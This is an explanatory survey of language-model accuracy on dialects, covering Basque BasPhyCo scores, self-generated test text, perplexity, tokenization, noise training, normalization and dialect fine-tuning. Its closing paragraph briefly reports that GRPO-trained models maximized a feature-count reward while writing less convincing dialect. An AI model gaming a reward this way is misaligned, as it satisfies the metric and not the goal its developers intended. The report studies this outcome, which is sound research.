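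A story that Llama loses at the first level is also lost at the other two, so its losses at the three levels are not independent evidence. The number of stories it solved completely fell from 64 to 42. If dialect had affected only the first question, Llama would have lost about nine of those 22 stories. The second question accounts for roughly seven more and the third for six, so dialect seems to have made each step harder.

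Llama completely solved 22 fewer stories in the Western version than in the standard one. Order stories made up most of that drop, falling from 22 to 8, while cloze stories fell from 42 to 34. In an order story, the model has to keep track of what each sentence does to the objects, so one unfamiliar verb may be enough to make it miss the conflict.

The gap between Italian and standard Basque is also much wider at the second level, consistency, than at the first. Llama classified 87.64% of the stories correctly in Italian, only 2.8 points more than in standard Basque, so the first score alone might suggest that it handled the two almost equally well. But its consistency was 65.27% in Italian, 17.6 points higher than in standard Basque. That difference is larger than the further 12.1 points it lost between standard and Western Basque.

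### A model that always answers "implausible"

About two-thirds of the stories are implausible, so a model that always answered "implausible" would score 67.1%. Only the two 70B models beat that score in either variety of Basque. Both Gemma models scored below it, even in standard Basque.

The Gemma models may still have understood something about the stories, since a model that can partly tell plausible stories from implausible ones can score below 67.1% if it answers "plausible" too often. *Balanced accuracy* helps detect this ability. It averages a model's accuracy on plausible stories and its accuracy on implausible ones, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The figures below come from the published scores for each type of story, and the gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

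| Model | Balanced accuracy, standard → Western | Balanced gap | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4 → 75.3 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 81.4 → 79.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | 69.5 → 66.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.1 → 61.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 → 57.3 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| LlaMAntino-3 8B | 52.2 → 51.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
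| Minerva 7B | 48.4 → 48.1 | 0.3 | −2.0 |

The last two rows show the models built for Italian. Minerva's ordinary score was two points *higher* in Western Basque, but its balanced accuracy was slightly below 50% in both varieties, so this gap is not evidence about the effect of dialect. LlaMAntino labeled nearly every story plausible.

Gemma 2 9B has the most misleading ordinary gap. It lost only five stories overall, which makes it look almost as robust as Latxa 3.1 70B. The number of correct answers for each type of story shows otherwise:

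| Type of story | Standard | Western | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible (117) | 87 | 69 | −18 |
| Cloze (117) | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| Order (122) | 63 | 81 | +18 |
| All (356) | 235 | 230 | −5 |

Gemma apparently answered "implausible" more often when the text was in dialect. Assuming it always gave one of the two permitted answers, it called 178 stories implausible in the standard version and 209 in the Western one. As a result, it got 18 fewer plausible stories right and 18 more order stories right, so the two changes cancelled out.

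The second level supports this explanation. If Gemma had understood the order stories better in Western Basque, it should also have found the conflicting sentences in more of them. It classified 18 more stories correctly but found the conflicting sentences in only one more, 17 instead of 16. An unfamiliar spelling may have made the stories look odd.

Guessing helps much less at the deeper levels. Five sentences make ten possible pairs, so a model that called every story implausible and picked two sentences at random would score about 10% on consistency. Llama 3.1 8B scored close to that in both varieties, which leaves little room for a dialect gap. The 70B models scored far above it, and only their results in BasPhyCo are very informative about dialect at all three levels.

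### Why did Latxa lose so little?

The comparison between the two 70B models is unusually well controlled because they have the same design and differ mainly in the Basque text used to train Latxa. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) made Latxa 3.1 by training the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 further on 4.3 million Basque documents from news sites, Wikipedia and other web pages, or about 3.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

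These are the numbers of stories that each 70B model solved:

| Level | Llama, standard | Latxa, standard | Llama, Western | Latxa, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (of 356) | 302 | 290 | 264 | 286 |
| 2 (of 239) | 114 | 115 | 85 | 112 |
| 3 (of 239) | 64 | 73 | 42 | 67 |

At the first level, Llama's gap is 34 stories (9.6 points) larger than Latxa's. This difference is probably real. If a fifth of each model's answers flipped independently, the margin of error would be about 6.6 points, though nobody has published the actual number of flips.

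Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that training in the target language makes a model more robust to variation within it. This is plausible because a model trained on billions of words of Basque has had more chances to encounter Western forms and learn how Basque words change.

But Latxa 3.1 70B also wrote the Western stories, so it may have used words that it handles well, which would make its gap too small. Invented words such as *totame* for "tomato" could also make Llama's gap too large.

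The standard scores fit this second explanation rather well. If the extra training had made Latxa better at Basque in general, it should also have done better than Llama on the standard version. Yet Llama classified 12 more standard stories correctly, and the two models did equally well at finding conflicts. Apart from a lead of nine standard stories at the third level, Latxa was clearly ahead only on the text it had written itself. But Llama may have learned enough standard Basque from its original training to do well at the first level, in which case the extra training would matter mostly for less common forms.

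Evidence from other tasks suggests that models do have an advantage on text they generate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 (all 2025) write texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. Each model then translated all the texts into English, and a separate program scored the translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on those of the other two. The models wrote repetitively in low-resource languages, each with its own habits, and Xu and colleagues link the advantage to this.

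That effect is modest, and it might be even smaller in BasPhyCo. Latxa had to rewrite existing stories, while the models in the translation experiment wrote new texts, though they were told to vary the topics, lengths and styles. Those models' advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when they also graded the translations, but BasPhyCo has stored answers and needs no grader. Still, a model rewriting stories in dialect has many chances to choose words familiar to it, and nobody has measured how much that matters.

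The smaller Latxa offers a partial test, because it was trained on Basque but did not write the stories. At the first level it solved 7 fewer stories, compared with 22 fewer for Llama 3.1 8B, which supports Bengoetxea and colleagues. At the second level, the number it solved fell from 56 to 43. That 23% loss was similar to those of Llama 3.1 70B (25%) and Gemma 2 27B (24%), which did not have the extra Basque training. Latxa 3.1 70B, which wrote the stories, lost under 3%.

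This comparison is also inconclusive. Latxa 8B is a weaker model, and weaker models may handle any change in wording less well. At the third level it solved 22 stories in Western Basque and 21 in standard Basque, too few to show much. The two Latxa models may also produce similar wording because they were trained on similar Basque text, in which case the 70B model's wording would suit the 8B model too.

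Latxa 3.1 70B identified the "power" state in 36% of cases in the standard stories but in only 14% in the Western versions it had generated itself, the largest fall for any state with more than ten cases. Many of these stories presumably involve switching something off, which is *itzali* in standard Basque and *amatatu* in Latxa's version. The example in Latxa's prompt contained *amatatu*, so the model didn't have to produce the word unaided. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just 36 such cases and the published figures for the separate states don't add up to the overall result.

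A third possibility is that Latxa is good at Western Basque in particular. Bengoetxea and colleagues suspect that Basque models are trained on a lot of Western text, since the models tend to produce Western forms. If so, the extra training did help, but the benefit might not extend to a dialect such as Souletin.

### Separating the explanations

The best test would be a set of Western stories written by speakers. If Latxa's gap stayed near one point, its training would probably explain the small difference. If the gap grew towards Llama's, much of Latxa's apparent robustness would have come from being tested on text it had generated. Llama's gap might also shrink, since a speaker wouldn't write *totame*.

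This would require rewriting only about 700 sentences, far fewer than each translator rewrote for Parallel XNLIvar. The 117 plausible stories contain 585 sentences, each cloze story adds one new sentence, and the order stories add none.

An easier option is to have another model write a second set of Western stories and test both models on both sets. If Latxa did equally well on the two sets, the self-generated text would not be the explanation. The other model would have to write good Western Basque, and a speaker would need to check its output, because errors could lower Latxa's score regardless of which model wrote the stories. The second Western version of BasPhyCo wouldn't work for this test, since Latxa wrote that one too. That version could help show how much of Llama's loss comes from non-standard spelling, but no model scores for it have appeared.

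To find out whether the benefit is limited to Western Basque, researchers would need the same stories in other dialects, preferably written by speakers.

### No results yet for newer models

There seem to be no published BasPhyCo scores for models newer than Latxa 3.1. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* reports results for four of the same models, but only on the Italian stories. Its scores are nearly identical to those of Bengoetxea and colleagues.

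Anyone can test a newer model on the stories, because *BasPhyCo*, the dataset's download page, has the standard and Western versions in separate files. The second and third levels would probably be the most informative, as even the best model in the 2026 study completely solved fewer than a third of the implausible standard stories. The files also include the answers, so a new model could score higher if its training data included them.

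## Why accuracy falls, and what reduces the fall

A model loses far more accuracy on some dialects than on others, as GPT-4's results in Cerkno and Torlak show. This may be because some dialects are further from the standard language, but the evidence depends on how researchers measure that distance.

### Distance from the standard

In XNLIvar, Bengoetxea and colleagues found that the Western Basque sentences were the furthest from the standard by edit distance, followed by the Central and then the Navarrese ones. In Parallel XNLIvar, the Western sentences are instead the closest, with an average of 15.56 edits, compared with 24.73 for Central and 29.36 for Navarrese-Labourdian.

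The dialect is the same in both datasets, but different people rewrote different sentences. The Central translator of Parallel XNLIvar often changed the word order, and edit distance counts a moved word as many changes. For example, in the prompt for the Western version of BasPhyCo, *Mikel lanera joan da* ("Mikel has gone to work") becomes *Mikel lanera jun de*, which takes three edits. Moving *lanera* to the end (*Mikel joan da lanera*) takes eight, although every word is still standard. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that many of the Central sentences changed a great deal, while the Western ones stayed close to the standard throughout. They doubt that edit distance captures how dialectal a sentence is, especially in a language with free word order.

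In the Spanish part of XNLIvar, the versions from Ecuador and Uruguay were the furthest from standard Spanish by edit distance, yet XLM-RoBERTa large usually scored highest on them. Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, but difficulty depends more on how common the resulting words are in the model's training data. Replacing *construcción futura* with *nuevos edificios* changes nearly every character, but the new words are common in standard Spanish. Changing *misma* to *mihma* takes a single edit but produces a word that may be very rare in the training data.

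Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that accuracy on Basque dialects falls as their distance from standard Basque grows. But the Navarrese items don't fit this pattern, and the Western dialect wasn't clearly harder than the Central one for XLM-RoBERTa.

Ljubešić and colleagues measured distance in three ways for the South Slavic dialects. The first two columns of figures show the average similarity of paired sentences, where 1 means identical, with edits counted in characters or in whole words. The next column shows how many of the 100 most frequent words the standard and dialect datasets share. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4 (January 2024 version) lost when given no examples in the prompt.

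| Dialect | Characters | Words | Shared frequent words | GPT-4's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerkno | 0.647 | 0.293 | 24 | 36.5 |
| Chakavian | 0.613 | 0.297 | 28 | 18.5 |
| Torlak | 0.698 | 0.376 | 39 | 4.3 |

Torlak is the closest to its standard by every measure, and GPT-4 lost the least accuracy on it. The measures match the losses less well for the other two dialects. Cerkno is closer to standard Slovenian in characters than Chakavian is to standard Croatian, and their word similarities are almost equal, but GPT-4 lost twice as much accuracy on Cerkno as on Chakavian.

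Only the number of shared frequent words clearly separates the two dialects in the right direction. This could matter because most such words are function words, which show how the parts of a sentence fit together. But a measure unrelated to difficulty would put three dialects in the right order by chance one time in six. Four words out of 100 also seem too few to explain a doubling of the loss. GPT-4's training data may simply have included more Chakavian than Cerkno, a difference that would not show up in any of these measures.

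### How surprising the text is to a model

Perplexity comes closer to measuring what a model knows. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))*

A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

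Tran and colleagues used Qwen2.5 0.5B (2024) to calculate the perplexity of each rewritten Vietnamese text and divided it by the perplexity of the standard original. They included only the parts the speakers had rewritten, so for NLI they compared the two hypotheses and left out the premise. The table shows the average ratio for each dialect beside the average gap of the ten models on VialectBench.

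| Dialect group | Perplexity ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.42 |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| Đà Nẵng to Bình Thuận | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Thanh Hóa | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Quảng Bình to Huế | 3.33 | 6.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. One of the ten tested models is a version of the Qwen model used to calculate the perplexities, but leaving it out barely changes the result. The northern rewrites had slightly lower perplexity than the standard originals, and they are the only rewrites on which the models did slightly better.

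The relation is much weaker when the same results are grouped by task:

| Task | Perplexity ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.44 | 2.55 |
| Emotion | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| NLI | 2.24 | 1.45 |
| Question answering | 2.39 | 5.21 |

The correlation here is only 0.31. NLI and question answering have similar ratios, but the gap is more than three times as large in question answering. Multiple choice has by far the lowest ratio and the second-largest gap.

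The difference makes sense because perplexity measures the text, not what the model has to do with it. An unfamiliar particle at the end of a hypothesis can raise perplexity without affecting the answer, while an unfamiliar question word can make the whole question unclear. Because the six dialect versions contain the same questions, these differences between tasks cancel out when dialects are compared on the same task, but not when tasks are compared with one another.

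Even across dialects, the correlation of 0.99 probably makes perplexity look more useful than it is. There are only six data points, and averaging over ten models and four tasks removes much of the noise. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation is about 0.5. Its gaps are all close to two points or less, so chance has a large effect on them, but GPT-4o may also handle many words to which a model as small as Qwen2.5 0.5B assigns low probability. Tran and colleagues warn that another model might rank the dialects differently, and that higher perplexity does not necessarily cause a larger loss of accuracy.

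The difficulty of predicting dialect text can't fully explain the fall in accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' tests of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), two of the larger models did worse on AAVE than on misspelled standard English that was equally hard to predict.

### Spelling and tokens

Dialect text can be hard for a model to predict, partly because of its spelling. Accuracy was usually lower on the respelled Spanish versions than on those with changed words, but each speaker rewrote different sentences, and the pattern has exceptions. With English training data, XLM-RoBERTa scored 79.49% on the Cuban items and 78.67% on the Ecuadorian ones.

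A better comparison would use the two Western versions of BasPhyCo, which contain the same stories. The original allowed non-standard spelling, and the later version did not. If a model did almost as well on the later version as on the standard stories, but clearly worse on the original, spelling would probably be the main obstacle. If it did equally badly on both Western versions, the obstacle would more likely be Western words and grammar.

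The result would need careful interpretation, because the prompts differ in more than spelling. Only the original prompt asked for text as close as possible to spoken language. Both prompts contained the same worked example, with non-standard spellings such as *ordenagaillua* for *ordenagailua* ("computer"), so the later version may contain such spellings too. In one sentence, the two versions use different auxiliary verbs, *da* and *dau*. A cleaner test would correct only the spelling of the original Western version.

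Unusual spelling lowers accuracy partly because of how models split text into tokens. A common word usually has a token of its own, and the model learns its meaning from many examples. Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, point out that even a small change to a word can lead to a different split. A model might have one token for *misma* but split *mihma* into two or three fragments that it has mostly seen in other words.

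Azurmendi and colleagues measured this kind of splitting in Basque. They built one tokenizer (a program that splits text into tokens) from standard text, one from social media and historical texts, and one from both. Each of their encoders uses the tokenizer built from its own training text. The table gives each tokenizer's average number of tokens per word and the accuracy of the corresponding large encoder on XNLIvar.

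| Text used for the tokenizer and encoder | Tokens per word, standard text | Tokens per word, social media and historical text | Accuracy on XNLIvar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.29 | 1.62 | 74.05% |
| Social media and historical | 1.37 | 1.42 | 63.68% |
| Both | 1.30 | 1.45 | 72.82% |

The standard tokenizer produces 26% more tokens per word for the varied text than for standard text. Some of that increase must come from old spellings and words from other languages, so the figure for modern dialect alone may differ.

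The last column suggests that splitting words has a limited effect on accuracy. The encoder with the standard tokenizer splits unusual words the most but scores highest on the dialect items. This is weak evidence, because its training text also differs from the others'. Counting the tokens in both versions of each XNLIvar item would show more directly whether models tend to miss the items whose words split into more pieces.

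### Training on varied text

If models do badly on dialect because their training text contains little of it, adding more should help. Azurmendi and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with their BERnaT encoders. Their standard collection has 1.22 billion words. To this they added 188 million words of social media posts and 21 million words from books written between the 16th century and 1975, mostly before standard Basque existed.

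The added text contains less dialect than one might expect. An automatic classifier labelled only about 14% of the sentences in the social media collection as non-standard, compared with 73% in the old books, so much of the non-standard text is either slang or centuries old.

Adding this text to the standard collection improved the large encoder on every non-standard task except XNLIvar, five of the six. For example, its score for detecting opinions about vaccines in tweets rose from 65.97 to 67.44, and its score for labelling parts of speech in historical texts rose from 75.84 to 76.33. The average over all six tasks rose by 0.6 points for the large encoder and by 0.3 points or less for the two smaller sizes.

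The large encoder's average score on nine standard tasks rose by about one point, so varied text did not seem to harm its standard Basque. But the gain came entirely from an 11.7-point rise on one task, finding which expressions refer to the same thing. Without that task, the average would have fallen by 0.3 points.

Azurmendi and colleagues think the size of the fine-tuning data explains the poor NLI results. The encoders learned NLI from 392,000 machine-translated pairs, while the vaccine task had only about 1,000 training examples. With so many standard examples, what an encoder learned from the original text may matter less. Fine-tuning the encoders on only a few thousand NLI pairs could test this, by showing whether the one trained on both kinds of text then does better on XNLIvar.

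The encoder trained only on social media and historical texts scored about ten points lower than the standard one on both the native Basque set and XNLIvar, so it was worse at NLI in general. It also had far less training text.

In a study of Japanese speech, Mizumoto and colleagues added about 2,500 dialect recordings to a training set of roughly three million standard ones. None of the test sentences were in the training data. For most dialects, this raised the ratio of the dialect score to the standard score. Training the part of the system that processes sound raised the ratio further, especially for the Tsugaru dialect, which had one of the lowest ratios. But the task was translating speech into English, and some of the benefit probably came from learning regional pronunciation, so the result may not carry over to written inference.

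### Adding spelling errors to the training data

When there is no dialect text to train on, researchers can add random spelling changes to the standard text. Aepli and Sennrich randomly selected 10% to 15% of the words in each training sentence and deleted, replaced or inserted one character in each word. "This is a short example" might become "This ius a short example". They wanted the model to rely less on exact spelling, so that it would cope better with dialect words that look similar to standard ones.

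A German BERT encoder fine-tuned to label parts of speech in standard German was 50.66% accurate on Swiss German without the added errors and 72.77% accurate with them. An encoder that had first been trained on Swiss German text improved from 72.1% to 82.11%, so the errors helped even when dialect text was available. Multilingual BERT scored 73.14% without them and gained only four points.

The model trained on clean text tended to label unknown words as names, adjectives or foreign words, and much of the large gain came from correcting this tendency. For example, it labelled the Swiss German *d* ("the") as foreign because *d* appeared in its German training data only as a French word. The model trained with errors relied more on the surrounding words and more often labelled *d* correctly as an article. NLI has no equivalent of this tendency, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

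The gain from adding errors to the training data was smaller when the task was to identify the topic of a news article. Accuracy rose from 63.34% to 68.48% for a model trained on Moldavian and tested on Romanian, and from 81.65% to 83.01% in the other direction. The method also worked less well between distant languages. Training on German with added errors lowered part-of-speech accuracy in Old French from 44.08% to 38.32%.

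*Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (2023) followed this up with three sentence-level tasks. The added errors helped in only one of them, and whether they helped depended on the type of task and how many words the training and test languages shared. There seem to be no published results for this method on XNLIvar. Random errors would at best prepare a model for respelled words such as *dantsari* for *dantzari* ("dancer"), but wouldn't teach it that Western speakers say *prakak* for *galtzak* ("trousers").

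### Converting dialect to the standard first

Another option is to change the input instead of the model. For *ViDia2Std*, Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026) collected 13,657 sentences from Facebook comments in all 63 provinces that Vietnam had at the time. Native speakers corrected typing errors and then rewrote each sentence in standard Vietnamese. The researchers trained models on these pairs to do the conversion automatically, which is called *normalization*.

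One of their examples shows why this can help. *Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô* means "My wife doesn't know you", but Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) translated it as "I don't know what you're saying". The model translated the sentence correctly once it had been converted to standard Vietnamese.

Ta and colleagues measured the benefit by running an existing sentiment classifier on 1,603 dialect comments before and after automatic conversion. Accuracy rose from 50.59% to 62.13%. Conversion corrected 265 wrong answers but made 80 right ones wrong, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar statistic of 99).

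The improvement was uneven. The classifier labeled far too many of the original comments positive, and only 32% of those labels were correct. This rose to 44% after conversion, mostly because the classifier recognized more of the negative comments. On comments that really were positive, conversion corrected 12 wrong answers but made 28 correct ones wrong.

The answers treated as correct are also in some doubt, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, not people, supplied them. The two models agreed fairly well on a sample of 300 comments, but both could have misread the same dialect words.

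Ta and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on the standard versions written by the speakers, which would show how much accuracy a perfect conversion could recover. VialectBench would be well suited to measuring this because every item has a standard original, but Tran and colleagues didn't test conversion on it.

Conversion also improved translation into English. Ta and colleagues translated 600 sentences with six systems and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each translation was acceptable. The share of acceptable translations rose from 11.3% to 22.3% for Microsoft's translator. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the six, gained the least, rising from 61.8% to 67.0%.

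In total, 583 translations became acceptable and 252 became unacceptable. Ta and colleagues examined the 252 and attributed 44 to the conversion and 90 to inconsistent judging. They didn't examine the 583 improvements in the same way, but inconsistent judging probably produced some of those too.

The main risk is what Ta and colleagues call over-normalization, in which the converter removes tone or replaces a specialized term with a more common one. In NLI, such a change could alter the correct label. A fair test would also have to run the converter on the standard items, because their scores may rise too. In the Arabic exam questions, translating everything into English raised both the dialect and standard scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

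### Adapting generative models

The methods above mostly concern encoders and small classifiers. For generative models, solved examples in the prompt can recover part of the loss, as they did for GPT-4 in Cerkno. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, took a more thorough approach, training three models further on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English and then fine-tuning them to follow instructions.

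The table compares the original models with versions fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The standard score is for GLUE, a set of English tests that includes NLI, and the dialect score is for VALUE, which rewrites GLUE items in AAVE. Scores are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Standard, before → after | Dialect, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
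| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at dialect. Llama's gap shrank almost entirely because its standard score fell. Gemma's shrank because it lost twelve points on the standard items and nine on the dialect items. VALUE is also an imperfect test of this training, since its dialect isn't one of the three the project targeted in its later stages (Australian, Indian and Northern British English).

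For those three varieties, Painter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on answers that Multi-VALUE's rules had converted into the target dialect. They then applied three further training methods that reward or favour dialectal answers. These had only small, inconsistent effects on most benchmarks but changed how the models wrote.

Six people, two per variety, compared how different versions of Llama answered everyday questions. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal than an ordinary instruction-tuned one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English the figure was 48%, so they saw no difference.

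Painter and colleagues conclude that understanding a dialect and writing it depend on different parts of the training. For example, a method called DPO trains a model to prefer the dialect version of an answer to the standard one. It produced the most recognizable Indian English, according to an automatic classifier, but it lowered the VALUE scores of Qwen and Gemma for all three target varieties, by as much as 5.9 points compared with fine-tuning alone. Llama's scores rose by one to three points, so the two abilities don't always move in opposite directions.

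Counting dialect features is also a poor way to judge dialect writing. A training method called GRPO, which rewarded models mainly for using features from a list of 135, produced the highest density of those features as measured by the program that gave the reward. But when Phi-4, a separate language model, compared answers from the three methods, it chose GRPO's as the most dialectal least often. One GRPO-trained model wrote of advice that would "align with me core values", using a Northern British *me* in an otherwise formal sentence.
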